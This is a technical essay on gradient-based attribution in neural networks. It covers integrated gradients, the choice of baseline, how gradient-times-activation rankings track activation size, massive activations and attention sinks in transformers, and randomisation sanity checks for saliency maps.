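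Completeness also allows different attributions for the same output. Suppose the output is the smaller of x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3, and the baseline is zero for both. Integrated gradients gives x₁ all the credit. The Shapley–Shubik method, which averages over every order in which the inputs could switch from baseline to actual value, gives each input ½. Both methods are complete, and Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one result over the other seems somewhat subjective. Ablation gives each input an effect of 1, because zeroing either one takes the output from 1 to 0, so the effects add up to twice the output.

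No complete score can match those ablation effects. Ancona and colleagues prove more generally that, unless the model behaves linearly, none of the methods they compare gives scores that add up to the true effect of removal for groups of every size. They illustrate this on a digit classifier by zeroing pixels one after another. Following the order from single-pixel ablation changed the output faster at first, but after about 20 pixels, following the order from integrated gradients had the larger effect.

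Grabska-Barwińska tested whether completeness improves explanations. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, biases account for much of the output. For a photograph of a gazelle, the products over the pixels added up to 1.12, while the class score was 18.3. She then removed the biases and retrained the network, which recovered more than 99% of its performance. In the retrained network, the products at every layer added up to the class score of 20.2. The signed maps became more accurate, but the maps of absolute values hardly improved. She concluded that completeness is not essential for interpretability.

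#### The dispute over hidden units

In the forum post *Interpretability*, researchers at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research defend integrated gradients for measuring how strongly units in one hidden layer affect units in the next. They add the axiom that if one rotates a layer's coordinates so that the activation vector lies along a single axis, that axis should get all the credit, because the activations along the others are zero. They argue that this rules out every integration path except the straight line.

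The axiom makes the importance score depend on activation. The post's defenders acknowledge in the comments that, for a single input, the direction that mattered is always trivially the direction of the activation vector. They therefore look for directions that the network reuses across many inputs. To combine the scores, they take the root mean square over a dataset, but the combined scores are no longer complete.

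One commenter rejected completeness and saw no reason to care about the gradient at the baseline. A defender replied that scores without some such bound hardly count as attributions, and asked whether the commenter would also reject Shapley values from game theory. For rankings, the commenter's position is stronger, because multiplying by a suitable constant makes most sets of scores add up to the right total without changing their order by absolute size.

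Another commenter asked whether ablating to the baseline would be faster. Ablation is faster for a single connection, but scoring every connection between two layers of d units each takes about d² forward passes, while integrated gradients takes about d backward passes for each step along the path. This is a good practical reason to use integrated gradients, but it doesn't help with choosing the baseline, and Apollo Research say they have no principled way to do that.

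### Edges, black pixels and constant shifts

Multiplying the gradient by the input can make the resulting map look like the input. Smilkov and colleagues point out that a black-and-white edge in a photograph can produce an edge in the map even if the gradient has none. If black pixels are 0, white pixels are 1, and the gradient is 0.2 on both sides of the edge, the products are 0 on the black side and 0.2 on the white side. The product map looks sharper than the gradient map, but all the extra detail comes from the photograph.

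When a score multiplies the gradient by the input, a pixel with a value of zero can never receive credit. If black is zero, the score will never highlight a black ball on a white background, even when the classifier recognises the ball correctly. Integrated gradients with a black baseline has the same problem, since the difference from the baseline is zero. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) gives a medical example. A model correctly predicts high risk for a patient whose blood sugar reading is zero, which would be fatal, but with a baseline of zero the reading gets no credit for the prediction.

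Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, showed that the map can change even when the function does not. They trained a digit classifier on pixel values from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and then built a second network for the same images with values from −1 to 0. Only the biases of the first layer differ. If every image shifts by m, a neuron with weights w and bias b₁ gets the new bias b₂ = b₁ − w·m, and its total input stays the same:

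w·(x + m) + b₁ − w·m = w·x + b₁

The two networks give the same outputs and the same gradients for corresponding images. Gradient × input gives different maps. Here is the calculation for one neuron with three pixels, where the bias is 0.1 in the first network and 0.1 + 0.6 + 0.2 + 0.8 = 1.7 in the second:

| Pixel | Weight | Value, first network | Product | Value, second network | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
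| White | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Grey | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 |
| Black | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −0.8 |

The neuron's output is 0.8 in both networks. The saliency ranking by absolute size is white, grey, black in the first network and black, grey, white in the second, which matches the activation ranking each time. The gradient ranking is black, white, grey in both. A shift changes the activation but not the gradient, whereas rescaling a hidden unit also changes the gradient to compensate.

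A suitable shift of the input can make the gradient-times-input map show any picture. For a chosen image x with gradient g, the shift m = s/g − x turns the product g·(x + m) into the desired map s wherever the gradient is nonzero. Kindermans and colleagues chose a hand-drawn cat as s. SmoothGrad does not remove the problem, because it averages the maps of many noisy copies of an image and keeps the weaknesses of the score used to make them.

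Multiplying by the input can still be valid. Zero means black in the first network and white in the second, so the products measure contributions relative to different baselines. Both sets of products are correct for this neuron. For example, changing the black pixel to white would raise the output by 0.8. The mistake is using zero as the baseline without checking what it represents.

### Choosing a different baseline

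The usual reply to these objections is to choose a better baseline. If the baseline is the darkest value in the dataset, it moves from 0 to −1 along with the data, and the scores in the example are 0.6, 0.1 and 0 in both networks. Kindermans and colleagues confirmed this for integrated gradients on their digit classifiers, but found that the same baseline fails when a chequered pattern is added to every image. The pattern shifts some pixels differently from others, and a uniform baseline can't match that. Using each pixel's mean over the dataset as its baseline solves this problem, because the mean shifts by the same amount as the pixel.

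Every baseline removes credit from some units and gives more to others:

| Baseline | Units that score zero whatever their gradient | Units with the largest differences |
|---|---|---|
| Black image | Black pixels | White pixels |
| Mean over a dataset | Units at their average value | Units far from their average value |
| Blurred copy of the image | Pixels that match their surroundings | Edges and fine texture |
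| Farthest valid pixel value | None | Pure black and pure white pixels |
| Activations on another prompt | Units with the same activation on both prompts | Units that change most between the prompts |

A mean baseline removes the credit that a hidden unit gets just for being large on every input. It also fixes the problem in the blood sugar example, because a reading of zero is far below average. Using a blurred copy of the image as the baseline is an intuitive way to represent missing detail, but it favours pixels that differ from their neighbours, so the map may again resemble an edge drawing.

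The valid value farthest from a pixel's own is black for light pixels and white for dark ones. For pixel values between 0 and 1, the baseline then differs from the pixel by 0.5 to 1. Pixel values can therefore change a score by at most a factor of two, and the ranking depends mostly on the average gradient. Sturmfels and colleagues object that such a baseline contains a lot of information about the original image, so it does not represent missing information.

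They also consider using random images as baselines. A random baseline pixel may happen to be close to the input pixel's value, in which case the input pixel wrongly receives almost no credit, so they suggest averaging the scores over many random baselines. Averaging removes these chance errors, but a pixel can still get no credit because of its value. In a linear model, the average score is the pixel's weight times the difference between its value and the average baseline value, so a pixel at that average still scores zero.

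#### Which baseline is neutral?

*Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) describes the baseline as an uninformative input to which the model gives a score near zero. Sundararajan and colleagues noted that a tiny, carefully designed change to a photograph can also produce a low score, so they wanted the baseline to carry no signal at all. For text they recommend a vector of zeros because, they say, training tends to give unimportant words small vectors. If they are right, the size of a word's vector is evidence of its importance, and a score that ignored it would lose information.

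Hentschel derives the baseline from the question "Why did the model predict this rather than a neutral value?" For a model that predicts a number, the neutral value is the average outcome. The model may not predict that value at the average input. For example, if f(x) = x² and x is equally often −1 and 1, the average input is 0 and the prediction there is 0, but the average outcome is 1. Hentschel therefore averages integrated gradients over real inputs whose predictions are close to neutral. All baselines that are neutral on average give attributions with the same total, but they can divide it differently among the inputs. Hentschel calls the alternatives biased, but this is true only for someone comparing the prediction with a neutral value. Someone who wants to know why one patient's prediction differs from another's needs the other patient as the baseline.

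#### The baseline in a test can reorder the methods

Tests of which scores work best also need a baseline, so they may not settle the matter. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2024) compared more than 15 attribution methods on an image classifier with the deletion test. This test replaces the pixels that a method ranks highest and rates the method higher the faster the class score falls. The order of the methods changed substantially depending on whether the replacement was zero, a mean, noise or a local average. The same happened with a second type of image classifier.

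The cause is visible in a linear model. Replacing an input with zero lowers the output by wᵢ·xᵢ, and Picard and colleagues prove that ranking by gradient × input is optimal for this test. Adding random noise between 0 and 1 instead changes the output by ½·wᵢ on average, whatever the input's value, and they conclude that ranking by the plain gradient is then optimal. Their proof has a sign error. Positive noise raises the output wherever the weight is positive, so the inputs must be ranked in the opposite order to make the output fall fastest. But they are right that the best order for the noise test depends only on the weights.

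In the investment example, zeroing the first investment loses far more money than zeroing the second. But adding 50 cents to each, which is the average amount of noise, gains only about $0.53 from the first and $5 from the second. Zeroing measures contribution relative to zero, while adding noise measures sensitivity, so a score can do well on one test and poorly on the other without being wrong.

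Picard and colleagues also found that the classifier confidently assigned a class to most of the baselines, even when the baseline filled the whole image. A patch that looks blank to a person may therefore still affect the model's prediction.

### Difference × gradient

Attribution patching scores each unit by difference × gradient, where the difference is between the unit's activation on the prompt and its baseline activation on a second prompt. Units that are equally active on both prompts therefore score zero. If the gradient is taken of the difference between two outputs, such as the scores of two names, units that raise both outputs equally also score zero.

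Activation size can still come back through the difference. Consider four units:

| Unit | Activation on this prompt | Activation on the other prompt | Gradient | Activation × gradient | Difference × gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 300 | 300 | 0.02 | 6 | 0 |
| T | 20 | 60 | 0.03 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| U | 2 | 5 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| V | 1 | 2 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The contrast moves S from first place to last, which is right if we want to know what changed between the prompts. The other three units rank in order of the size of their differences (40 for T, 3 for U and 1 for V), even though V has the largest gradient. The logarithm formula for gradient × activation applies here with the difference in place of the activation. If every unit is 10% more active on the second prompt, the differences are proportional to the activations, so the contrast doesn't change the order.

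A ranking by difference × gradient can therefore look unrelated to activation size and still depend very little on the gradient. The right comparison is a ranking by the size of the difference alone. The forum post *Do we need sparsity afterall?* ranked neurons in Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, by difference × gradient, and found that the selected neurons had standardised activation peaks about 93% higher than average. It describes these results as highly experimental. The higher peaks might mean that the gradient picked out neurons with clearer roles, but they could also arise because multiplying by the activation difference favours neurons with large swings. Ranking the same neurons by the size of the difference alone would show how much of the 93% increase remains without the gradient.

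## Correlation checks between the saliency and activation rankings

One way to check a saliency ranking is to leave the gradient out, sort the units again and see how much the order changes. Ranking units by the size of the activation difference alone is one case of this. The check takes less compute than any other because it needs no ablations or further passes through the network. It measures how redundant the gradient is, but doesn't test whether the gradient is accurate.

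### Four checks

Each check starts from |a| and |g| for the units in one layer, at one token position, on one input. The first step is to remove every unit with an activation of zero, because such units score zero in both rankings and make them look alike. Sundararajan and Taly (2018), in *A Note about*, demonstrated this with pairs of random positive vectors. When half of the entries were zero in both vectors, Spearman's coefficient was above 0.8. If a fraction p of the units is zero in both rankings and the other values are unrelated, the coefficient for a large number of units is

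ρ = 3p / (3p + (1 − p)²)

This gives 0.86 for p = 0.5 and 0.98 for p = 0.8, which is roughly the share of black pixels in an image of a handwritten digit. For a sparse autoencoder with 131,000 latents, of which about 100 are active, it gives 1.000.

#### Rank correlations

One check is to compute Spearman's coefficient between saliency |a·g| and activation size |a|, and again between |a·g| and gradient size |g|. If the coefficients are 0.95 for activation and 0.2 for the gradient, activation size determines nearly all of the saliency ranking. If both are high, units with large activations also tend to have large gradients, and the first coefficient alone would be misleading.

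The correlation also depends on whether the products of gradient and activation are signed or absolute. If the gradients in a layer have equal magnitude and random signs, the rank correlation with activation is 1 for the absolute products and about zero for the signed ones.

#### Top-k overlap

One check compares the overlap between the two top-k lists with the overlap expected by chance. Two unrelated top-k lists drawn from n units share k²/n units on average, or k/n of the list. For the top 50 of 1,000 active units, that is 2.5 units, with a standard deviation of about 1.5. The overlap is worth reporting at several values of k, because it always reaches 100% when k equals n.

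The percentage of selections that two rankings share is hard to interpret without knowing how much they would share by chance. Le (2026), in *Support or Magnitude?*, ranked about 100,000 training examples by several scores computed inside small language models and selected 30,000 by each score, so two unrelated scores would share about 30% of their selections. In one model, a score based on the average size of each example's positive attributions shared 72% with a ranking by activation, far more than chance. A score for how widely the attributions were spread over the model shared 19% with a ranking by gradient × activation, which is less than chance.

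#### Share of the log variance

Since the log of the score is the sum of log|a| and log|g|, its variance can be split between the two. The share due to activation is

cov(log|a|, log|a·g|) / var(log|a·g|) = (σa² + r·σa·σg) / (σa² + σg² + 2r·σa·σg)

where σa and σg are the standard deviations of the two logs and r is their correlation. The gradient's share has the same form with the two swapped, and the shares add up to 1. For spreads of 1.5 and 0.5 and no correlation, activation accounts for 90% of the variance. With r = −0.5, its share rises to 107% and the gradient's falls to −7%, which means that the gradients partly cancel the differences in activation.

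This check also gives a lot of weight to units at the bottom of the list. A gradient of a billionth has a very large negative logarithm, so a few such units can account for most of the variance even though their ranking is of no interest. Units with a gradient of exactly zero have no logarithm at all. Researchers should leave out units whose gradients are too small to compute reliably and report how many they excluded.

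#### Shuffled gradients

The fourth check shows how much correlation the spreads of the two factors would produce by themselves:

1. Keep every unit's activation and reassign the gradients among the units at random.
2. Multiply, and compute Spearman's coefficient between the new products and the activations, using absolute values.
3. Repeat 1,000 times to get a range of coefficients.
4. See where the real coefficient falls in that range.

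A coefficient above the range means that units with large activations tend to have large gradients. A coefficient below it means that they tend to have small gradients, which can happen when strong activations saturate the output or when the units have different arbitrary scales. A coefficient inside the range gives no evidence of either relationship.

Shuffling tests whether activations and gradients are related to each other, not whether the gradients are accurate. In a linear model whose weights are unrelated to the size of its inputs, the real coefficient usually falls inside the shuffled range, even though every product is exactly right. A coefficient inside that range is therefore not a sign that the gradients are noise.

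### Correlating a product with one of its factors

Because |a·g| contains |a|, the two would correlate even if the gradients were random numbers. The correlation between their logs would be 0.71 if log|a| and log|g| had the same spread. Statisticians have known about this problem for more than a century. Tu (2016), in *Testing the relation between percentage change and baseline value*, calls it mathematical coupling, which occurs when someone correlates two variables and one contains all or part of the other.

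Karl Pearson showed in 1897 that unrelated quantities can correlate once they are divided by the same number. If x, y and z are unrelated but equally variable, x/z and y/z correlate at about 0.5. *Noise leads to the perceived increase in evolutionary rates* retells his illustration. A biologist divides the lengths of two leg bones by the length of an arm bone and expects a high correlation to confirm that the bones belong together. An imp has secretly shuffled the bones between skeletons, but the correlation is still high. Shuffling gradients among units tests for the same effect in saliency rankings, because any correlation with activation that remains can't depend on which unit each gradient came from.

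Two products that share a factor can also have correlated rankings. Sundararajan and Taly multiplied the nonzero pixels of digit images by random vectors, which stood in for the gradients of a randomised network. Two such maps of the same image had an average rank correlation of 0.424 in absolute value, although they shared only the image.

Medical research has many examples with change scores. Tu describes a study in which two blood measurements, aldosterone and renin, correlated at only about 0.22, while the ratio of aldosterone to renin correlated with renin at −0.84. The study concluded that the ratio depended on renin, but dividing by renin would have produced a strong negative correlation anyway. *Recovery after stroke* gives the general formula for the correlation between a patient's first score and the later change. The same formula, apart from a sign, gives the correlation between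 log activation and the log score. If the first scores vary much more than the later ones, the correlation approaches −1 whatever the treatment did. Stroke researchers still dispute this criticism, and *Proportional Recovery After Stroke* treats coupling as one of several "supposed confounds".

#### Zero is the wrong benchmark

Berrie, Arnold and colleagues (2024), in *Depicting deterministic variables within directed acyclic graphs*, call associations that arise from coupling tautological and point out that they are neither erroneous nor biased in statistical terms. The error is in attributing them to a causal mechanism. For example, it would be wrong to conclude from a correlation of 0.7 between the saliency and activation rankings that the model relies on its most active units.

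The benchmark can even reverse a conclusion. Tu re-examined 47 gum lesions that surgeons had treated to make the pockets between tooth and gum shallower. The depth before surgery correlated at 0.354 with the percentage improvement. Compared with zero, this was significant (P = 0.015) and suggested that deeper pockets improved by a larger percentage. But the depths before and after surgery correlated at r = 0.207. If the percentage improvement had been unrelated to the original depth, the expected correlation would have been

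√((1 − r)/2) = √(0.793/2) = 0.63

The observed value was significantly lower than that (P = 0.014), so deeper pockets had improved by a smaller percentage.

Tu objects to benchmarks that assume the two components are unrelated, because measurements before and after a treatment usually are related. Shuffling the gradients likewise assumes that they are unrelated to the activations, but in a ReLU network the two may be negatively related only because the units' scales are arbitrary. The range of coefficients from shuffled gradients is therefore a reference point for describing the ranking, and a coefficient outside it is not a sign of a defect.

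#### Why the correlation can't measure accuracy

The correlation between score and activation does not show whether the scores are correct. In a linear model where the gradient-times-activation scores are all exactly right and the gradients are unrelated to the activations, randomly shuffling the gradients among the units would make most of the scores wrong but leave the correlation about the same.

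A low correlation is no more reassuring than a high one, because noise in the gradients can produce it. Suppose the logs of the activations and of the true gradients are independent, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.5. Accurate scores then correlate with activation at 0.89 in logs. Multiplying every gradient by random noise whose log has a standard deviation of 1.5 lowers the correlation to 0.53. The ranking then looks much less dependent on activation size, but only because it has become less accurate.

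The checks are still useful for planning experiments. If the two top-50 lists share 45 units, ablating all 50 units on each list will probably give similar results, so the five units unique to each list are the ones to test.

### Pooling layers and positions

Researchers often score every unit in a model and compute one correlation for the whole collection. But typical activation sizes differ between layers, so a pooled correlation can describe the layers and hide what happens inside them. Here are two invented cases, each with ten layers of 100 units, where every activation in a later layer is larger than every activation in an earlier one:

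| Scores | Coefficient in each layer | Pooled coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Larger in every later layer, but in reverse order of activation within each layer | −1 | 0.98 |
| The same range in every layer, and in order of activation within each layer | 1 | about 0.1 |

In the first case, the saliency and activation rankings disagree in every layer, but the pooled coefficient suggests near-perfect agreement. In the second, activation determines the full saliency order within each layer, but the pooled coefficient barely shows it.

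In real models, activation size varies strongly with depth. Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, ran 27 openly available models on the same 5,000 texts. In some, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, the largest activation in a layer jumps early on and then stays high through many layers. In others, including Google's Gemma models, it grows gradually and often peaks near the end. Activation size also varies by component type. In 22 of the 24 models in the main comparison, the largest activation overall was in the residual stream (the running vector that each block adds to), so a list that mixes residual coordinates with attention head outputs compares quantities on different scales, as does a list that mixes layers.

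The remedy is to run every check separately within each layer and token position and report the median coefficient and the range. If a group has too few active units for a stable result, one can rank all the units together, subtract each group's average rank from the ranks of its units, and correlate the results. Le made this adjustment for training examples, with groups defined by task type, answer length and how predictable the model found the answer. In the smallest model, the correlation between the average-attribution score and the activation score fell from 0.61 to 0.41. Its correlation with gradient × activation fell from 0.44 to 0.14, so most of that agreement came from differences between the groups. In another model, however, the adjustment slightly raised the correlation between Le's two attribution scores, from 0.49 to 0.52.

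A researcher may have good reason to rank units from all layers in a single list, for instance to find the components behind a behaviour. The pooled coefficient describes that list correctly, but it should be reported with the coefficients within each layer.

### Very large activations in transformers

Transformers contain a few activations so large that they can reach the top of a product ranking with very small gradients. Researchers call them massive activations. A common definition requires an absolute value above 100 and more than 1,000 times the median for the same token. By that definition, Chen, Tian and colleagues found them in 20 of the 24 models in their main comparison. The table gives the peak activation for five of the models and the median absolute activation in the same token's vector:

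| Model | Peak | Median for the same token | Peak divided by median | Meets the definition? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B-it | 696,320 | 31.2 | 22,300 | Yes |
| gpt-oss-20b | 43,008 | 5.94 | 7,240 | Yes |
| Qwen3-8B | 17,664 | 3.14 | 5,630 | Yes |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 7,968 | 13.9 | 573 | No |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 956 | 3.42 | 280 | No |

The second-to-last column also shows how many times smaller than typical the peak unit's gradient would have to be for its product to match a median unit's. In Qwen3-8B, this factor is more than 5,000.

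Model size predicts peak activation size poorly. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, had peaks 14 to 23 times lower than conventional models of similar size. A result about activation size from one family of models may therefore not hold for another.

#### The same coordinates on almost every input

*The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes massive activations as nearly constant values at fixed coordinates of the vector, mostly at the first token or at delimiters such as punctuation. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) traces them to one layer, after which the affected token's properties stay highly consistent across inputs and later layers. According to *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026), they emerge when the value of a single input channel passes a threshold.

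An activation that hardly changes from one input to the next can't explain why the model answered two prompts differently, but it can still contribute to both answers. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) describes massive activations as working like bias terms, and *Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction* (2026) cites evidence that unusually large coordinates in the last layer give frequent words a constant boost. Such a unit may correctly rank high for its contribution when the baseline is zero, but its score is close to zero when the baseline comes from another prompt.

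Massive activations affect the four checks differently. Spearman's coefficient barely changes, because a massive activation is only one rank among several thousand. In a model like Qwen3-8B, an ordinary correlation between |a·g| and |a| would be close to 1 even if the other coordinates showed no relationship, unless the peak unit had a very small gradient. This is a good reason to use ranks or logarithms. The same few coordinates can appear in the top-k list on every prompt. Checking each position separately doesn't remove them, because they are extreme even compared with other coordinates of the same token, so it helps to report the overlap with and without them.

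#### Large gradients at the first token

First tokens often have unusual gradients as well. Many attention heads give much of their attention to the first token even when it carries little information, a pattern that researchers call an attention sink. Chen, Lin and Yao (2026), in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, showed that this also concentrates gradients there. An attention head's output at a later token t is a weighted sum of vectors from earlier tokens, called values. By the chain rule, the gradient for the value at token s is

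gradient at s = Σₜ (attention from t to s) × (gradient at t)

Suppose 1,000 later tokens all have the same gradient. If each attends to the first token with a weight of 0.5, the first token receives 500 times that gradient. A token that each attends to with a weight of 0.01 receives 10 times that gradient.

Chen, Lin and Yao measured gradients of the training loss just after the normalisation that precedes attention. In the models they tested, including Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, the first token's gradient was typically 10 to 100 times the average for the next 31 tokens. As the gradient passes back through the normalisation, it shrinks roughly in proportion to the length of the token's vector, which is extremely long for the first token.

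Activation size and gradient size are therefore related at the first token, but the relationship depends on where they are measured. Just after the normalisation, the activations are of ordinary size and the gradients are very large. Just before it, the activations are enormous and the part of the gradient that comes back through attention has shrunk, though the part that comes back through the skip connection has not. Pooling the first token with the others mixes these effects with differences between units, so the first token should be checked separately.

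Changes to training or architecture can remove much of the pattern. When Chen, Lin and Yao trained models with a modification that weakens the gradients passing through the values, the massive activations largely disappeared but the attention sinks stayed. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) reports that adding a gate to the output of attention in Pythia-410M reduced the massive activations, the large first-token gradients and the concentration of attention.

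### Published comparisons

Few publications print a saliency ranking and an activation ranking side by side. *From Activation to Intervention* comes close, with a table of the eight highest-scoring SAE latents in a vision model. The output in this case is the activation of another latent, which summarises the whole image. Each score adds up the absolute products of activation and sensitivity over the relevant image patches:

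| Rank by score | Average activation | Average sensitivity | Rank by sensitivity alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 339.67 | 0.016 | 3 |
| 2 | 238.85 | 0.004 | 146 |
| 3 | 59.24 | 0.008 | 20 |
| 4 | 33.04 | 0.006 | 51 |
| 5 | 77.92 | 0.005 | 71 |
| 6 | 19.03 | 0.007 | 37 |
| 7 | 11.48 | 0.005 | 99 |
| 8 | 56.13 | 0.003 | 203 |

Across these eight latents, the activations differ by a factor of up to 30 and the sensitivities by a factor of about 5. The score has a rank correlation of 0.76 with activation and 0.57 with sensitivity. Activation accounts for 78% of the log variance of the product of average activation and average sensitivity.

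These figures can't be generalized to the whole layer, because all eight latents in the table were chosen for their high scores. A latent with a small gradient can still score high if its activation is large, and vice versa, so selecting by score distorts the relationship between activation and gradient. A proper check needs to include all the active latents.

The contrast between 2nd and 146th place also exaggerates the disagreement, because the sensitivity ranking includes latents that are inactive on the image, and zeroing those would change nothing. In a wider test, *From Activation to Intervention* found that 96% of the top 128 latents by sensitivity were inactive throughout the selected patches. If the proportion is similar here, only about six of the 145 latents with higher sensitivity than the second-place latent are active, and the table lists six. Among active latents, it would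 therefore rank about seventh by sensitivity. Activation still raises it to second place, but this is a much smaller move than one from 146th.

Another comparison shows far less overlap. In *Beyond Input Activations*, Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025) ranked the latents of an SAE on Gemma 2 9B in two ways as the model answered questions about short passages: by average activation, and by the average product of activation and gradient. They took about 51 latents from the top of each list, and only about nine (18%) were on both.

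Whether an overlap of nine is large depends on the number of candidates, which is not reported. About 103 latents were active at a time. If those had been the only candidates, chance would have given an overlap of 50%. But different latents are active at different words, so a whole passage must have more candidates, and with 2,000 of them chance would give under 3%. The product list also leaves out every latent with a negative average score, however active it is, which lowers the overlap for reasons unrelated to gradient size.

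Shu and colleagues also compared the lists for different questions about the same passage. The activation lists overlapped by 90%, while the product lists overlapped by 50%. They conclude that the gradient picks out the latents that matter for each answer. This is plausible because most of the text is the same and only the gradient depends directly on the answer. But noisy gradients would also make the lists differ between questions, so the lower overlap alone can't establish their conclusion.

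Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, found little difference between gradient scores with and without multiplication by the input. They scored the steps in language models' written reasoning by their influence on later steps, then tried deleting steps, starting with the lowest-scoring, for as long as the model could still reach the right answer. A better ranking should leave fewer steps. For a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on a set of mathematics problems, the plain gradient left 27.8% of the steps, gradient × input 29.2% and integrated gradients 26.1%.

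These results don't show that the three rankings agree, because different sets of steps can have the same size. The deletion procedure can also make up for a poor ranking, since it tests every deletion and reverses the harmful ones. Deleting steps in random order left 30.0%, less than one percentage point more than gradient × input.

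## Replacing the gradient or the weights with noise

A randomised control replaces part of a calculation with noise and measures how much of the result remains. If a saliency ranking stays nearly the same when random numbers replace the gradients, activation size must account for most of it. Researchers have also randomised the weights of whole networks and the labels in their training data. Those experiments are better known, but they show less clearly how much activation size contributes.

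### An image multiplied by random numbers

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) kept an image fixed and multiplied it by each of two random vectors that stood in for gradients. The structure of the image dominated the products, most of all for sparse images such as handwritten digits. The product is zero at black pixels whatever the noise, so the digit's shape appears in every map.

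In images with few zeros, the outcome depends on how much the pixel values vary. If two scores share their activations but have unrelated gradients of equal spread, their logs correlate at σa² / (σa² + σg²). This is the square of each score's own correlation with log activation:

| σa | σg | Correlation of each score with log activation | Correlation of the two scores in logs | Spearman's coefficient for the two scores |
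|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The coefficient of 0.424 that Sundararajan and Taly measured on the nonzero pixels of digits is close to the middle row.

The result also depends on the type of noise. Adebayo and colleagues used uniform and truncated normal noise. The logs of the absolute values of normally distributed numbers have a standard deviation of 1.11, and those of real gradients may vary much less. Suppose the standard deviation is 1 for the log activations but only 0.3 for the real log gradients. The real scores then correlate at 0.64 with scores made from normal noise, but at 0.92 with scores made from noise that has the same spread as the gradients. Normal noise would therefore make the ranking look less dependent on activation than it is. Shuffling the real gradients among the units avoids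 this.

### Randomising the weights

In their best-known experiment, Adebayo and colleagues replaced the weights of Inception v3 with random numbers in 17 steps, starting at the output and working down to the input. The network had been trained to classify images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. After each step they recomputed the saliency maps for the same photograph of a bird. By the last step, nothing the network had learned was left, so a map that depends on what it learned should have changed substantially.

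The plain gradient and Grad-CAM did change. With gradient × input and integrated gradients, the bird's outline was still visible after many steps of randomisation. The absolute scores kept a high rank correlation with the originals, but the signed scores' rank correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. Randomising only one layer at a time also preserved the visible structure of the image.

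In a linear model w·x with random weights, the gradient map is white noise. Gradient × input multiplies that noise by the image and returns a noisy copy of it, so the outline comes from the image.

Adebayo and colleagues also checked whether their similarity measures are high for any two maps. The correlation between gradient × input maps and pure noise was only about 0.001. Noise multiplied by the image would be a fairer comparison, because gradient × input maps contain the image and pure noise doesn't.

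#### Outlines without multiplication

A map from a random network can show outlines even when the gradient isn't multiplied by the input. A convolutional layer, the standard building block of image classifiers, applies the same small filter at every position, and this alone can make edges visible in the gradient.

An edge can stand out in the gradient even when the filter is untrained. For example, a filter with weights 2, −1 and −0.5 slides along a row of pixels whose brightness jumps from 1 to 3. ReLUs set the negative results to zero, and the output is the sum of the rest. The gradient is 0.5 in the flat stretches on both sides of the jump, and −1.5, −0.5, 2 and 1 at the four pixels around it. It differs there because two ReLUs are off at the jump, while all the ReLUs in the flat stretches are on.

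Adebayo and colleagues derived the same effect for a two-dimensional filter. According to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), SmoothGrad's map on Inception v3 turned into something like a noisy edge detector instead of dissolving into noise. This effect may also explain that result.

#### Random labels

Adebayo and colleagues also shuffled the labels of the training images and trained digit classifiers until they fitted more than 95% of the shuffled labels. Such a network has memorised its examples and can only guess on new ones. For a test image of a 0, many scores from gradient × input and integrated gradients had different signs from those in a network trained on the true labels. The digit was still clearly visible in the maps, so an analyst could have mistaken them for real explanations.

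*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) compared integrated gradients with and without multiplication by the input, including on a digit classifier trained on random labels. The maps with multiplication followed the shape of the digit, while the averaged gradients alone looked random. This is good evidence that the multiplication put the digit into the map.

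### Why the sign matters

Sundararajan and Taly, two of the inventors of integrated gradients, replied to an earlier version of this work. They argued that its results came from two choices, taking absolute values and including black pixels. They repeated the weight randomisation on 50 digit images and compared integrated gradients before and after:

| Scores compared | Rank correlation after randomisation |
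|---|---|
| Absolute values, all pixels | Nearly 1 |
| Absolute values, nonzero pixels only | About 0.4 |
| Signed values, all pixels | 0 |

The middle result is close to 0.424, the value for images multiplied by random vectors, as we would expect if randomising the output layer had turned the gradients into noise.

An invented example with five pixels shows how the absolute and signed correlations can differ so much:

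| Pixel value | Trained gradient | Product | Random gradient | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.4 | 0.40 |
| 0.8 | −0.4 | −0.32 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.20 | −0.5 | −0.25 |
| 0.3 | −0.5 | −0.15 | 0.6 | 0.18 |
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.06 | −0.7 | −0.07 |

Both sets of products rank the pixels by brightness if we ignore their signs, so the Spearman correlation between the two sets is 1, but it falls to 0 if we keep the signs. The second pixel lowers the trained network's output by 0.32 and raises the random network's output by 0.36, yet a map of absolute values shows it as almost equally important in both.

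Sundararajan and Taly therefore recommend showing positive and negative scores separately. In their digit images, whole strokes had the same sign in the trained network, while the signs in the randomised networks were scattered. The class score also dropped in the randomised networks, so the total of the attribution scores, which completeness ties to the class score, fell towards zero, though a map scaled to full brightness hides this.

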